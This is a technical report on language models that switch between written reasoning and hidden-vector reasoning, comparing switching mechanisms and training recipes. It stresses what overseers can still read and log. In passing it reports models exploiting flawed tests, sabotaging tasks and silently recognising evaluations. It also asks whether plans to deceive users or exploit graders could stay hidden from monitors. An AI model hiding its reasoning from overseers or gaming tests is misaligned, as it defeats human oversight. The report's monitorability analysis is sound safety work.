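# Language models that learn when to reason in text and when to reason in hidden vectors

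## How a language model can reason in text, in hidden vectors, or in both

A large language model is a neural network that produces text one small piece at a time. On a hard problem, it usually writes out intermediate steps before it answers, and anyone with access to the transcript can read them. Since late 2024, researchers have also built models that do some or all of this intermediate work without writing it out. Instead, the network feeds a long list of its internal numbers back into itself and continues from there. A hybrid reasoner is a model that uses both methods within one answer. The switch is the part or behaviour of the model that decides at each step which method to use next, and training shapes how it decides. Reasoning without text can take far fewer steps, which saves computing time, but it leaves an overseer with much less to read.

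### The generation loop

A model reads and writes tokens, which are words or fragments of words from a fixed vocabulary. For each token the model stores an embedding, a vector (an ordered list of numbers, often several thousand long) that represents the token at the input. Generation starts with the embeddings of the question. They pass up through a stack of layers, each of which recomputes a vector for every position, and the vector that leaves the top layer at the latest position *t* is the hidden state, $h_t$. A matrix $W$ converts $h_t$ into one score for each token in the vocabulary, and the softmax function converts the scores into probabilities that add up to 1:

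$$p_t = \mathrm{softmax}(W h_t)$$

The software then draws one token from these probabilities, appends that token's embedding to the input and runs the layers again. It repeats these steps until the model produces a token that marks the end.

One pass through a language model's layers allows only a fixed amount of sequential computation. Astral Codex Ten's *The Specter Of Neuralese* estimates that current frontier models have around 100 layers. To do more sequential computation than one pass allows, a model has to feed results from its top layer back into its bottom layer, and an ordinary model can do this only through the token it generates. Later positions can also use what each layer computed at earlier positions, but that information moves only from lower layers to higher ones. *Chain of Thought Monitorability* (Korbak, Balesni and colleagues, 2025) concludes that any sufficiently long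 chain of serial reasoning must pass through written tokens at some point.

Chain-of-thought is reasoning that a model writes out in tokens before its answer. Hashim (2026), in *What's neuralese and why is everyone so concerned about it?*, compares it to jotting down the working of a maths problem on a scratchpad. The comparison is fair, but a scratchpad need not record everything. *State over Tokens* (2025) argues that the tokens hold what the next pass needs, which can be much less than the model computed, and that their plain English meaning may not match how the model uses them.

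### Latent mode changes one step of the loop

In text mode the loop runs as above. In latent mode the software skips the draw and feeds the hidden state straight back. Writing $e_{t+1}$ for the next input and $y_{t+1}$ for the drawn token, the rule has two cases:

$$
e_{t+1} = \begin{cases} \mathrm{Emb}(y_{t+1}), \quad y_{t+1} \sim p_t & \text{in text mode} \\ h_t & \text{in latent mode} \end{cases}
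$$

*Demystifying Hidden-State Recurrence* (Yang, Chen and colleagues, 2026) and *Hybrid Reasoning Agents* (Zou, Qi and colleagues, 2026) each present a hybrid reasoner that starts from this rule. A hidden state can replace an embedding because the two have the same length, and the layers stay unchanged. A latent step adds no word to the transcript and involves no randomness, because what came before it fully determines the vector.

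Feeding back the top layer's hidden state is hidden-state recurrence. There is a milder alternative, the soft token, which Zhang, He and colleagues (2025), in *Soft Thinking*, built by averaging word embeddings, each weighted by its probability:

$$e_{t+1} = \sum_{k} p_t[k]\, \mathrm{Emb}(k)$$

If the model gives "add" a probability of 0.7 and "multiply" 0.3, the next input is 0.7 times the embedding of "add" plus 0.3 times the embedding of "multiply". This mixture, called a soft token, always lies among the embeddings the model has already learned, and *SofT-GRPO* (2025) gives this as the reason models can use soft tokens without extra training.

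Hidden states are not guaranteed to resemble the token embeddings that a model normally takes as input. When Özeren and Assenmacher (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning for Latent-Space Thinking in LLMs*, switched on latent steps in a 1.5-billion-parameter model that had not been trained to use them, it produced brackets and stray syllables. (Parameters are the adjustable numbers in a network.) Zhang and colleagues expected the problem to get worse with size. Models above about 7 billion parameters usually keep separate tables for embedding input tokens and scoring output tokens, so their hidden states and embeddings are in different spaces. Zhang and colleagues thought this gap would be hard to close even with extensive retraining. Their view now looks too pessimistic, because Yang and colleagues trained hidden-state recurrence in an 8-billion-parameter model, and Zou and colleagues used it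 in models of up to 14 billion parameters, with a small adapter network that moves each hidden state towards the embedding space.

One weakness of soft tokens is that the mixture may convey little more than its most probable token. In *LLMs are Single-threaded Reasoners*, Wu, Lu and colleagues (2025) gave a 32-billion-parameter model the full mixture, the most probable token alone, and the second most probable token alone. The full mixture and the top token led to nearly identical predictions, while the second token led to quite different ones. Plain soft tokens also scored below ordinary sampling on average across eight benchmarks in all three models they tried. Zhang and colleagues had reported gains of up to 2.48 points, in part with the same models, so the benefit is in dispute. The finding is mildly good news for an overseer, since the top word of a soft token probably conveys most of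 what the step passed on.

Reasoning can be unreadable even when a model writes it in tokens instead of vectors. In *Thinking Without Words*, Ramji, Naseem and Fernandez Astudillo (2026) trained models to reason in a reserved set of new tokens with no human meaning. For a problem about a car journey, the working was a row of letter codes. The model samples these tokens in the usual way and they appear in the transcript, so this is still text generation under the definition used here.

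### Coconut, the first version

*Training Large Language Models to Reason in a Continuous Latent Space* (Hao, Sukhbaatar and colleagues, 2024) introduced this form of hidden-state recurrence. Its method, Coconut (Chain of Continuous Thought), uses two written boundary tokens to mark where a run of latent steps begins and ends. The software inserts the opening token directly after the question, runs a fixed number of latent steps and then inserts the closing token. The researchers also tried using a small classifier to determine when to stop, but it worked about as well as the fixed number, which they kept for simplicity. In the main experiments, the model therefore did not learn when to switch between text and latent reasoning.

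The researchers trained the model in stages, starting with ordinary written solutions. At stage *k*, they replaced the first *k* written steps with latent steps, using two for each written step in the mathematics experiments. Nobody knows what the correct vector for a step would be, so the model got no target for the latent steps. It learned to make them useful only through training to predict the remaining text.

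The base model was GPT-2, which was small and already old. On GSM8K, a set of grade-school word problems, Coconut answered 34.1% correctly, compared with 42.9% for the same model with written reasoning and 16.5% with no reasoning. Coconut generated about 8 tokens per problem, while written reasoning took 25. Without the staged training, it answered 14.4% correctly, no better than the model with no reasoning.

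The order reversed on ProsQA, a logic puzzle that requires finding a path through stated relations, where Coconut scored 97.0% and written reasoning scored 77.5%. Hao and colleagues attribute Coconut's higher score to its vectors holding several candidate paths at once. That is hard to accept as the full explanation, because a control model they trained in the same stages, but with a blank "pause" token in place of each latent vector, scored 96.6%. On GSM8K, the same control scored 24.1%, ten points below Coconut. The vectors seem to have helped with the arithmetic, but the training schedule accounts for nearly all of the gain on the logic puzzle.

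### What a hybrid reasoner adds

A hybrid reasoner learns when to switch between text and hidden vectors. In Yang and colleagues' system, the model learns when to emit the opening boundary token, and can emit it several times in one answer or not at all. Zou and colleagues kept text because search engines and Python interpreters accept only text. Their agent reasons in latent mode and switches to text to call a tool.

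A small invented problem shows the difference. A baker fills 4 trays with 12 rolls each and sells 30 rolls. How many are left?

In text mode, the model writes 4 × 12 = 48, then 48 − 30 = 18, and answers 18, so every intermediate result appears in the transcript. A purely latent model emits the opening boundary token, runs perhaps four latent steps, emits the closing token and answers 18. If it answered 22 instead, a reader couldn't tell from the transcript whether the multiplication or the subtraction went wrong. A hybrid reasoner might do the multiplication in a latent span (an unbroken run of latent steps), then write 48 − 30 = 18 in text and answer 18. A reader can check the subtraction but can't see how the model got 48.

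Real latent steps may not match the lines of a written solution so neatly, though they sometimes come close. Hao and colleagues multiplied the first latent vector of a word problem by the output matrix $W$, as if choosing a token, and found intermediate values of the calculation among the highest-scoring tokens. A wider comparison, *Are Latent Reasoning Models Easily Interpretable?* (2026), also found that latent steps often encode the correct working, so they can be readable even though they aren't written as text.

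### Two ways of training and one way of scoring

Supervised fine-tuning trains a model on worked examples. For each token in the example solution the software checks how probable the model thought that token was, and adjusts the parameters to make it more probable. The quantity to minimise is the sum of the negative log-probabilities,

$$\mathcal{L} = -\sum_{t} \log \pi_\theta(y_t \mid x, y_{<t}),$$

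where $x$ is the question, $y_t$ the token at position *t* of the solution and $\pi_\theta$ the model with parameters $\theta$. A token with probability 0.9 adds about 0.1 to the sum and one with probability 0.1 adds about 2.3, so the surprises dominate. In Coconut-style training latent steps drop out of the sum, and the correction reaches them only indirectly, through the text that follows. Where the examples contain boundary tokens, the model learns to switch where the examples switch, for good reasons or bad.

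Reinforcement learning does without a model solution. The model makes its own attempts and a reward tells it how they went. The usual method in this field is group relative policy optimization (GRPO), which *DeepSeekMath* (2024) introduced. The model answers the same question several times, a program or another model assigns each answer a reward $r_i$, and the algorithm compares that reward with the rest of the group:

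$$A_i = \frac{r_i - \mathrm{mean}(r)}{\mathrm{std}(r)}$$

The result is the advantage of answer *i*. *DeepSeek-R1* (DeepSeek-AI, 2025) used 16 attempts per question. If 4 of the 16 are right and get a reward of 1, and the rest get 0, each right answer has an advantage of about 1.7 and each wrong one about −0.6. Training then makes the tokens of the right answers more probable and those of the wrong answers less probable. It also limits how far the model can move in one update and penalizes differing from a reference copy. When the reward covers only the final result, every token in an answer has the same advantage, including any boundary token that opened a latent span.

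A latent step has no sampled token, so there is no token probability to raise or lower, and training methods for hybrid reasoners have to work around this. In Özeren and Assenmacher's experiments, GRPO raised a text model's score on MATH-500, a set of competition problems, from 22.0% to 38.7%, but raised the score of its Coconut-style counterpart, which reasons only in latent steps, from just 8.5% to 9.2%. They suggest that GRPO had almost nothing to optimize because the latent model wrote no reasoning before its answer.

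DeepSeek-AI rewarded its first reasoning model for correct answers and a required format, but did not constrain how it reasoned. The model's chains of thought mixed English and Chinese and were hard to read. When training the successor, the company added a reward for keeping to one language, accepting slightly worse performance to make the reasoning easier to read.

AUROC (the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve) measures how well a score separates two kinds of case, such as transcripts in which a model cheated and transcripts in which it did not. It equals the probability that a randomly chosen cheating transcript gets a higher score than a randomly chosen honest one. A value of 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. AUROC summarizes ranking across all alarm thresholds, so a detector with a high AUROC may still do poorly at the threshold its operator picks. Özeren and Assenmacher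 saw this with a small network that predicted from latent steps whether an answer would be right. Its AUROC was high, but its F1 score, which combines missed cases and false alarms at one threshold, was lower.

### Why overseers read chains of thought

Korbak and colleagues, some forty researchers from AI companies, government institutes and universities, argue for having a monitor, a person or program that checks for signs of misbehaviour, read the reasoning that models write. On hard enough tasks, a model has to write its reasoning down because it can only carry out a long calculation by feeding written steps back in as input. On easier tasks, it often does so anyway. Models caught exploiting a flawed test or sabotaging a task have often stated the plan in their chains of thought, with phrases such as "Let's hack".

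Later evidence on monitoring written reasoning is mixed. Business Standard's *Future AI models may lie to appear safe in tests* describes an OpenAI study that asked 13 reasoning models to alter their written reasoning, for example by avoiding certain words. They succeeded between 0.1% and 15.4% of the time, which suggests that those models would have had trouble altering their reasoning to mislead a monitor. The Decoder's *AI safety tests have a new problem* reports on an Anthropic tool that translates a model's internal vectors into English. In 10 of 16 evaluations of Claude Opus 4.6, the tool found signs in more than 5% of cases that the model recognised it was being tested. In most of those evaluations, the written reasoning almost never mentioned this. Korbak and colleagues had acknowledged from the start that chains of thought are incomplete, but argued that an imperfect monitor is still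 worth having.

Latent mode undermines the stronger half of their case, that a long calculation has to pass through words, because a hidden state can travel from the top of the stack back to the bottom. Korbak and colleagues warn that latent reasoning models might not need to verbalise any of their thoughts, and would then lose the safety advantage of chain-of-thought. They recommend that developers weigh this before adopting such an architecture and document the decision if they deploy the model. They also suggest studying hybrid approaches, which might keep part of the reasoning visible. But a hybrid reasoner doesn't need to write out any step it can do in latent mode. It would write such steps only out of habit, which training can change.

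The issue became more widely known in September 2026, when *The Information* reported that OpenAI had built its Astra model on a new architecture that could make its reasoning harder to monitor. Ryan Greenblatt, an AI safety researcher quoted by Hashim, said that, if true, this might be the worst development for AI safety so far. The public experiments on learned switching are much smaller. Nearly all use models with 14 billion parameters or fewer, and they mostly test mathematics, which involves few steps that anyone would want to hide.

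They leave two questions open for anyone who builds or evaluates a hybrid reasoner. When training rewards correct answers, and perhaps short ones, which steps does the switch learn to keep in hidden vectors? Does anything ensure that sensitive steps, such as a plan to deceive a user or exploit the program that grades the answers, stay in text?

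## Choosing the mechanism that switches between text and latent reasoning

A switching mechanism needs a rule for starting a latent span, a rule for ending it, and an input for the model during the span. Published designs differ on all three. The choice affects accuracy and determines whether a transcript shows that the model reasoned in latent mode.

### Boundary tokens

The most direct approach is to let the model switch by generating a special token. Yang and colleagues added three tokens to the vocabulary of Qwen3-8B, an open 8-billion-parameter model. One opens a latent span, one closes it, and one is a placeholder for each latent step. Their system, SWITCH, generates text until it produces the opening token. It then feeds each hidden state back, unmodified, as the next input, as in Coconut. After a minimum of $K_{\min}$ latent steps (4 by default), the model may produce the closing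 token and return to text.

In this design, the model decides when to enter latent reasoning. At every text position it can choose the opening token over the rest of the vocabulary, but it does so in few places. After supervised training, the token's probability averaged 0.85 at positions labelled as the start of a latent span and 0.003 at random other positions. One token after the labelled position, it was about two in a million.

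The required minimum of four latent steps largely determines when the model leaves latent mode. The closing token's average probability was at least 0.99 at each of those four steps, so without the minimum the model would almost always leave as soon as it entered. In Yang and colleagues' MATH-500 results, correct answers that used latent mode averaged 1.86 spans and 7.43 latent steps, and wrong ones averaged 1.40 spans and 5.60 steps. Both work out to 4.0 steps per span, exactly the minimum. Yang and colleagues attribute this to their training data, where the closing token always came at a fixed distance from the opening one. Anyone who adopts the design unchanged is therefore setting the span length by hand.

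Without a minimum length, the span shrinks to a single pass through the network. Yang and colleagues report 53.0% accuracy on MATH-500 with no minimum and 70.0% with a minimum of four passes. The true effect may be smaller, because the two figures come from different training checkpoints.

Zou and colleagues kept the sampled opening token in their system, HybridAgent, but changed the latent input and the exit. They pass each hidden state through an adapter called HybridLink before feeding it back:

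$$e_{t+1} = \mathcal{R}(h_t) = h_t + W_2\,\phi(W_1 h_t)$$

$W_1$ and $W_2$ are learned matrices, and $\phi$ is a simple nonlinear function. The first term keeps the hidden state unchanged, so the adapter only has to learn a correction that moves the hidden state towards the word embeddings. The adapter adds about 10 million parameters to a 4-billion-parameter model.

To test whether the adapter helped, Zou and colleagues trained a 14-billion-parameter model with five versions of it. On MATH-500, the model scored 71.4% with no adapter, 83.6% with a single learned matrix, and 88.2% with the full version, so most of the gain came from having any learned map between the two spaces. Removing the copied term from the full version lowered the score by 2.4 points. On MuSiQue, a set of factual questions that require combining several documents, the score rose from 24.5% with no adapter to 34.5% with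 the full one. An adapter isn't strictly necessary, since SWITCH reached 79.3% on MATH-500 with raw hidden states in a smaller model. But SWITCH's training differed in many other ways, so Zou and colleagues' comparison better isolates the adapter's effect.

The exit rule uses the adapted vector. At every latent step, the software compares it with the embedding of each token in the vocabulary, using cosine similarity, which measures how closely two vectors point in the same direction. The span ends when the nearest token is the closing one:

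$$\arg\max_{v}\ \cos\big(\mathcal{R}(h_t),\, \mathrm{Emb}(v)\big) = \text{closing token}$$

The model samples the opening token, so two runs on the same question can enter latent mode at different points. The latent steps are deterministic, so the same text before entry always leads to the same exit. The software also enforces a minimum of 16 steps and a maximum of 256, so Zou and colleagues are only partly right that span lengths emerge dynamically and follow no preset configuration. The exit test also finds the nearest word for every latent step, which gives an overseer a rough way to read the span.

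HybridAgent's prompt also instructs the model to use latent mode only inside the reasoning block, to begin and end that block in plain text, and to write key facts, decisions and conclusions in text. These instructions are useful to an overseer, but the rules for entering and exiting latent mode don't enforce them.

### A gating head

Zhou, Su and colleagues (2026), in *Learning When to Think Aloud in Latent Reasoning*, took the decision out of the vocabulary. Their system, VITAL, adds a gate, a small two-layer network that reads the current hidden state and outputs a probability of text mode:

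$$g_t = \sigma\big(W_2\,\mathrm{ReLU}(W_1 h_t)\big)$$

The function $\sigma$ maps any number into the range from 0 to 1, and ReLU replaces negative numbers with zero. If $g_t$ is at least 0.5, the model writes a token and takes its embedding as the next input. Otherwise it writes nothing and takes $h_t$ as the next input. VITAL needs no separate exit rule, because the gate runs again at every step. The gate operates only between a pair of written markers, and after the closing marker the model writes its answer as ordinary text.

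The gate can switch far more often than a boundary token can. Zhou and colleagues trained it on solutions that kept about a fifth of the tokens in each reasoning step and replaced each run of dropped tokens with a single latent step. The resulting text is fragmentary, with a much larger share of numbers than a normal chain-of-thought and fewer connecting words. On four sets of arithmetic word problems, a 1-billion-parameter model used about nine steps per problem, counting both text and latent steps. A reader would see many of the intermediate results but might have to guess what each number refers to.

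The operator can also adjust the threshold. Lowering it from 0.5 would make the model write more without retraining, though the model would not have been trained on the resulting pattern of switching. With boundary tokens, the software can similarly reduce the opening token's probability or ban it. When Zou and colleagues banned it in one test, HybridAgent continued in text but was less accurate.

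### Blending instead of switching

Yue, Jin and colleagues (2025), in *Hybrid Latent Reasoning via Reinforcement Learning*, avoided the choice between modes. Their method, HRPO (hybrid reasoning policy optimization), samples a token at every step and then mixes latent information into that token's embedding before feeding it back. The latent part, $s_{t+1}$, is a rescaled soft token. Writing $u$ for the embedding of the sampled token and $m_t$ for the weight on the latent part, the gate is:

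$$r_t = \sigma(W_a u + b_a), \qquad i_t = \sigma(W_x u + b_x)$$

$$a_t = \exp\big(-c\, r_t \odot \mathrm{softplus}(\Lambda)\big), \qquad m_t = \sqrt{1-a_t^2}$$

$$e_{t+1} = a_t \odot u + m_t \odot i_t \odot s_{t+1}$$

The symbol $\odot$ multiplies two vectors entry by entry, $c$ is a constant, and $\Lambda$ is a learned vector. Softplus turns any number into a positive one, which keeps $a_t$ between 0 and 1. When $a_t$ is near 1, the input is almost entirely the sampled word. The square root makes the latent part's weight larger than $1 - a_t$, so it is 0.14 when $a_t$ is 0.99 and 0.31 when $a_t$ is 0.95. The second gate, $i_t$, then scales the latent part down.

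Training starts with $a_t$ close to 1, so at first the model behaves almost like an ordinary language model. In the runs Yue and colleagues tracked with a 1.5-billion-parameter model, the weight on the latent part rose steadily. The mixing applies only during reasoning, and the final answer is ordinary text.

Both $r_t$ and $i_t$ depend only on the embedding of the sampled word. A trained model therefore gives the word "so" the same mixing weights wherever it appears, whether or not the model was certain of it. HRPO's gate can only learn which words should carry more latent information, whereas VITAL's gate takes the hidden state as input, so its output can vary with the context.

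Yue et al. chose a blend for HRPO after simpler inputs failed. When they fed raw hidden states back during reinforcement learning, the 1.5-billion-parameter model wrote nonsense and earned no reward. Soft tokens alone did as well as the blend for a few hundred training steps, and then the reward collapsed. Yang et al. and Zhou et al. both made raw hidden states work, but they first introduced latent steps gradually through supervised training, which HRPO skips. Raw hidden states probably failed for Yue et al. more because the model lacked this preparation than because of any limit of hidden-state recurrence.

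Strictly speaking, HRPO has no switch. The model generates text at every step, so there are no latent spans, and the method saves time only if the model generates less text.

A recent method produces a similar blend without training. Yu, Sun and colleagues (2026), in *CoTS*, set the weight on the soft token from the probabilities of the two likeliest words:

$$\alpha_t = \frac{p_2}{p_1 + p_2}$$

If those probabilities are 0.90 and 0.05, the soft token gets a weight of about 0.05. If they are 0.40 and 0.30, it gets 0.43. The weight can't exceed one half, so the sampled word always supplies at least half of the input. HRPO doesn't guarantee this, because training can push $\Lambda$ as far as the reward favours. In a 9-billion-parameter model, the average weight was only 0.042.

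Holding the weight fixed at that average lowered the mean score over six benchmarks from 81.48% to 78.97%, which Yu and colleagues take as evidence that adjusting the weight at each step matters. This evidence is weak because three of the six benchmarks have only 30 questions each but count as much toward the mean as one with 1,319. About five extra correct answers on the small benchmarks would account for the difference.

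### Fixed rules based on confidence

The alternative to a learned switch is a rule that a person writes down. Shi, Asi and colleagues (2025), in *SwiReasoning*, left the model's parameters alone and switched according to entropy, a measure of how widely the model spreads its probability over possible next words:

$$H_t = -\sum_{v} p_t[v]\,\log p_t[v]$$

Entropy is low when one word dominates and high when many are plausible. Each time the mode changes, the software stores the current entropy as a reference value. In latent mode, it returns to text as soon as entropy falls below the reference. In text mode, it switches to latent mode when entropy rises above the reference, but only after a minimum number of text steps. Shi and colleagues added the minimum to keep the model from switching back and forth because of brief uncertainty.

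The latent input is a soft token, since an untrained model can't use raw hidden states. The software mixes in the embedding of the marker that normally starts a reasoning block when the model enters latent mode, and the embedding of the end marker when it leaves. It mixes in less of each as the output gets longer. The software also caps the number of returns to text. From half the cap onwards, it inserts the end-of-reasoning marker at each return. Beyond the cap, it inserts the words "The final answer is" and allows only a limited number of further tokens.

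In *THINKROUTER*, Xu, Yu and colleagues (2026) switched in the opposite direction. Their model samples a word when the probability of the most likely next word is below a threshold, and otherwise takes a soft token. They picked the threshold for each dataset from values between 0.4 and 0.9, using ten sample questions.

The two rules rest on different ideas about uncertainty. Shi and colleagues think a model should keep several continuations open while it is uncertain, which a soft token might allow, and commit to words once it is confident. Xu and colleagues noticed that when models reasoned entirely in soft tokens, their wrong answers usually contained fewer low-confidence steps than their right ones. They hypothesize that averaging many weak candidates blends incompatible continuations, and that the resulting noise builds up into confidence in a bad solution.

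Both teams report higher average accuracy than ordinary sampling on Qwen3 models of 1.7, 8 and 32 billion parameters, so the direction of the rule may not matter most. As a control, Xu and colleagues picked the mode at random at each step, which usually scored below their rule but above soft tokens alone. Some of the benefit therefore seems to come from interrupting soft tokens with sampled words, whatever triggers the interruption. The gains also depend on the model. When Yu and colleagues ran SwiReasoning on newer models, it beat ordinary sampling by 4.7 points on a 4-billion-parameter model and by 0.2 points on a 9-billion-parameter model from the same family.

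The direction of the switch also affects how easily an overseer can interpret the latent steps. ThinkRouter uses soft tokens only where one word is fairly likely, and at a high threshold the vector stays close to that word. The software also records the most likely word at each of these steps to check whether the model has finished reasoning. SwiReasoning uses soft tokens where the model is uncertain about the next word, so the most likely word is a poorer guide to the mixture.

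Designers of trained switches disagree in the same way. Yang and colleagues labelled uncertain passages as latent in their training examples, while Zou and colleagues favoured latent reasoning for confident ones.

### The rules on one example

The table follows a model through five positions in the baker problem (4 trays of 12 rolls, 30 sold), using invented values. SwiReasoning starts in text mode with a reference entropy of 0.60. It can switch to latent mode immediately, but after each return to text it must complete two text steps before switching again. ThinkRouter's threshold is 0.7. The table holds the values fixed for comparison, although in a real run every latent step would change what follows.

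| What comes next | SWITCH: probability of the opening token | VITAL: gate probability | SwiReasoning: entropy | ThinkRouter: top word's probability |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| "48" | 0.003, text | 0.88, text | 0.33, text | 0.90, latent |
| A linking phrase | 0.48, opens a span | 0.10, latent | 1.28, latent | 0.40, text |
| "30" | Latent (minimum stay) | 0.74, text | 0.50, text | 0.80, latent |
| Another linking phrase | Latent (minimum stay) | 0.22, latent | 1.03, text | 0.50, text |
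| "18" | Latent (minimum stay) | 0.93, text | 0.13, text | 0.97, latent |

At the second position, SWITCH's opening token is the most likely token, so the model produces it. The minimum of four latent steps then covers the rest of the table, including the final subtraction, which is latent only because it falls within that minimum. HybridAgent would stay latent for at least sixteen steps.

VITAL writes the numbers and skips the phrases between them. SwiReasoning switches to latent reasoning at the second position because the entropy, 1.28, is above the reference of 0.60, and 1.28 becomes the new reference. The entropy then falls to 0.50, so the model returns to text immediately and 0.50 becomes the reference. At the fourth position the entropy is above the reference again, but the model must stay in text because it has completed only one text step since its return. ThinkRouter does the opposite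 of VITAL at every position. HRPO would write a word at all five positions, each with some latent information mixed in.

### What an outsider can log

With boundary tokens, each switch appears in the output as a token. An ordinary token log shows where a span opened and closed, and SWITCH's placeholders show how many steps it lasted. Someone with access to the token probabilities can also record where the model almost opened a span but wrote a word instead. A provider could strip these tokens from what users see, but couldn't remove the opening token from the run, because the model takes it as input.

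VITAL's gate makes a binary decision inside the network and doesn't need to produce a token when it does. The software records a marker for each latent step, so transcripts show where the gaps are, but the model's next input is the hidden state, not the marker. A developer could therefore omit the markers without changing the answers, and the transcript would look like terse notes. How much an outsider can learn about the switching depends on what the developer chooses to record.

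When a model blends text and latent reasoning, there is no switch between them to log. An HRPO transcript has a word for every step and looks like ordinary chain-of-thought, so a reader who didn't know about the gate would have no reason to suspect that anything was missing. The only extra data to log are the mixing weights, one for each entry of the vector at every step, which Yue and colleagues summarise as an average. Because HRPO's gate depends only on the sampled word, anyone with the model's parameters can compute the weights from the transcript, but the weights measure only how much latent information the model passed on, not what it was.

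Fixed rules are the easiest to audit because anyone who has the next-word probabilities and the settings can recompute each decision and check that the software followed the rule. Even with a fixed rule, further training of the underlying model could change those probabilities, and therefore how much the model reasons in text.

The latent vectors are harder for an outsider to obtain. Latent steps involve no randomness, so someone with the model's parameters and a complete record of the tokens and steps could in principle regenerate the vectors by rerunning the model, but a user who sees only the text can't. Standard software can also cause problems. Yang and colleagues warn that ordinary text-generation software skips the latent steps without reporting an error, so a developer could end up training one process and deploying another. Zou and colleagues had to extend existing software because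 it did not support latent steps across several rounds of tool use.

Of the learned designs, boundary tokens are the easiest to oversee, because they appear in the output by default and are simple to ban. But none of the rules for entering latent reasoning described here checks whether a step is sensitive. The fixed rules depend on the model's confidence, and the learned ones on whatever patterns training rewarded.

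## Preparing training examples that show the model when to switch

A language model trained only on ordinary text has not seen a boundary token, and a newly added gate has not learned when to open. Most developers therefore begin with supervised fine-tuning on worked solutions marked to show which parts to leave unwritten. HRPO is an exception, which Yue and colleagues trained with reinforcement learning alone. The other designs need many marked solutions, 54,000 for HybridAgent and about 386,000 for VITAL, so developers use software to mark them. The published marking rules differ on which parts to hide.

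### Four rules for what to hide

SWITCH's training examples use hidden vectors for the passages where the base model's predictions are uncertain. Yang and colleagues took written solutions from OpenR1-Math, a public collection of mathematical reasoning, and measured the entropy of the base model's next-token prediction at every position. They then put boundary tokens around each unbroken run of high-entropy positions, following the rule in SwiReasoning.

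*Learning to Reason over Continuous Tokens with Reinforcement Learning* (Zhao, Xu and colleagues, 2026) does the reverse. Its system, HyRea, learns from solutions in which latent steps replace the low-entropy parts, where the model is confident. According to Papernotes' summary of the paper, the software splits each solution at line breaks and full stops, then replaces the steps with the lowest entropy first. The idea is that a vector can replace a predictable step without losing much, but may lose a detail from a surprising one.

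Zhou and colleagues scored tokens by importance rather than confidence. The scores come from LLMLingua-2, a model that other researchers built to shorten prompts. It learned from GPT-4's judgements of which tokens matter, and it scores each token using the words on both sides. VITAL's examples keep the highest-scoring fifth of the tokens in each step as text. Zhou and colleagues rank tokens within each step because ranking them across the whole solution often left text in only one or a few steps, and performance fell.

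Zou and colleagues used two signals to choose which steps in HybridAgent's training examples would be latent. They split each solution into steps and had OpenAI's GPT-6.1 Sol and GPT-5.6 Luna label each step as text or latent. They also ran the base model over the same solution, averaged its entropy across each step, and treated low-entropy steps as candidates for latent mode. They don't explain how they resolved conflicts between the two signals. Another language model then checked whether it could still follow the agent's decisions with the latent parts hidden. Where it couldn't, the software put the missing steps back into text. Tool calls and their results always stayed in text.

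### One solution under each rule

A problem from Zhou and colleagues' paper shows how much the rules differ. A car travels at 80 miles per hour and has been driving for 6 hours. How much longer must it drive to cover 1,000 miles in total? A written solution might read:

*The car has gone 80 × 6 = 480 miles. To find what is left, subtract that from the total: 1000 − 480 = 520 miles. At the same speed, the rest takes 520 ÷ 80 = 6.5 hours.*

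Zhou and colleagues marked a version that contains only the equations, and the VITAL row below shows their marking. The other rows are invented, on the assumption that the model is sure of the arithmetic, unsure of the phrases that introduce the second and third calculations, and least sure, on average, of the second sentence. HyRea replaces two steps in this example. Each ellipsis marks a gap that latent steps fill.

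| Recipe | What a reader still sees |
|---|---|
| SWITCH | The car has gone 80 × 6 = 480 miles. … 1000 − 480 = 520 miles. … 520 ÷ 80 = 6.5 hours. |
| HyRea | … To find what is left, subtract that from the total: 1000 − 480 = 520 miles. … |
| VITAL | … × 6 … − 480 … 6.5 |
| HybridAgent | … To find what is left, subtract that from the total: 1000 − 480 = 520 miles. At the same speed, the rest takes 520 ÷ 80 = 6.5 hours. |

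With SWITCH's marking, a reader can check all the arithmetic but can't see the reason for subtracting. HyRea's marking shows that reason, but the reader can't check the 480 or the final division. In VITAL's version, 480 appears only when the next step uses it, and 520 never appears. HybridAgent's judges would keep the last sentence because it states the answer. The model that checks the visible text might also restore the first sentence, since nothing else explains the 480.

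SWITCH and HyRea both hide the phrase "At the same speed, the rest takes", although SWITCH selects uncertain text and HyRea selects confident text. This can happen because SWITCH selects runs of individual positions, while HyRea selects whole steps. Suppose a 20-token step opens with three tokens at an entropy of 1.5, and the other 17 have an entropy of 0.05. SWITCH could hide the uncertain opening, and HyRea could hide the whole step because its average entropy is only 0.27.

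### Evidence that the choice matters

Zhou and colleagues tested their importance scores by training a 1.7-billion-parameter model on three versions of the examples. Average accuracy over four sets of arithmetic word problems was 65.4% when the examples kept the most important tokens, 64.1% when they kept random ones and 62.1% when they kept the least important. Coconut, which writes out none of its reasoning, scored 62.0%, about the same as keeping the least important tokens.

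Keeping the most important tokens gave the best result on all four sets, and the 3.3-point gap between the best and worst versions is probably real. The 1.3-point lead over keeping random tokens is less certain, because Zhou and colleagues report only one run of each version. They also varied the share of tokens kept from 20% to 100%. Accuracy generally rose as the examples kept more text, but the reasoning also got longer.

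HyRea's entropy rule looks weaker in a similar test. In the Papernotes summary of results for a 7-billion-parameter model on four mathematics benchmarks, average accuracy was about 49.7% whether the examples replaced low-entropy steps or random ones. The low-entropy version used about 6% fewer tokens, but that advantage is uncertain because the summary gives different token counts for the same model in two places. The results were also measured after reinforcement learning, which may have overwritten much of what the model learned from the labels.

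Neither Yang and colleagues nor Zou and colleagues report comparing their entropy rule with the opposite one. Someone building a hybrid reasoner therefore has little evidence on whether to put the uncertain steps or the confident ones in hidden vectors, and could reasonably choose based on what an overseer needs.

### Replacing text gradually

The model also has to learn to do something useful in the latent steps that replace the marked text. Yang and colleagues warn that if these steps replace all the marked text at once, the model treats them as empty. SWITCH therefore trains first on solutions that still contain the marked text between the boundary tokens, so the model learns where to put the tokens before it has to reason in latent mode.

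Latent steps then replace the marked text in stages. At stage $k$, a span $m$ with $|S_m|$ tokens of text gets this many latent steps:

$$n_m^{(k)} = 2 \cdot \min(k,\, |S_m|,\, 8)$$

A three-token span gets two latent steps at stage 1, four at stage 2 and six from stage 3 onwards. A long span can reach 16 latent steps. By stage 8, any span shorter than 16 tokens can have more latent steps than it had tokens, so these examples don't train the model to save computation on short passages.

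Yang and colleagues call this schedule parallel because every span in a solution changes at the same time. They also tried a sequential schedule, which converts the leftmost span first and adds one more span at each stage. They found the parallel schedule substantially better, though they give no figures. They argue that the sequential schedule leaves most of the solution as ordinary text, which the model can predict well without using the latent steps. When every span changes at once, much more of the remaining text depends on those steps. This explanation is plausible, but they did not test it separately.

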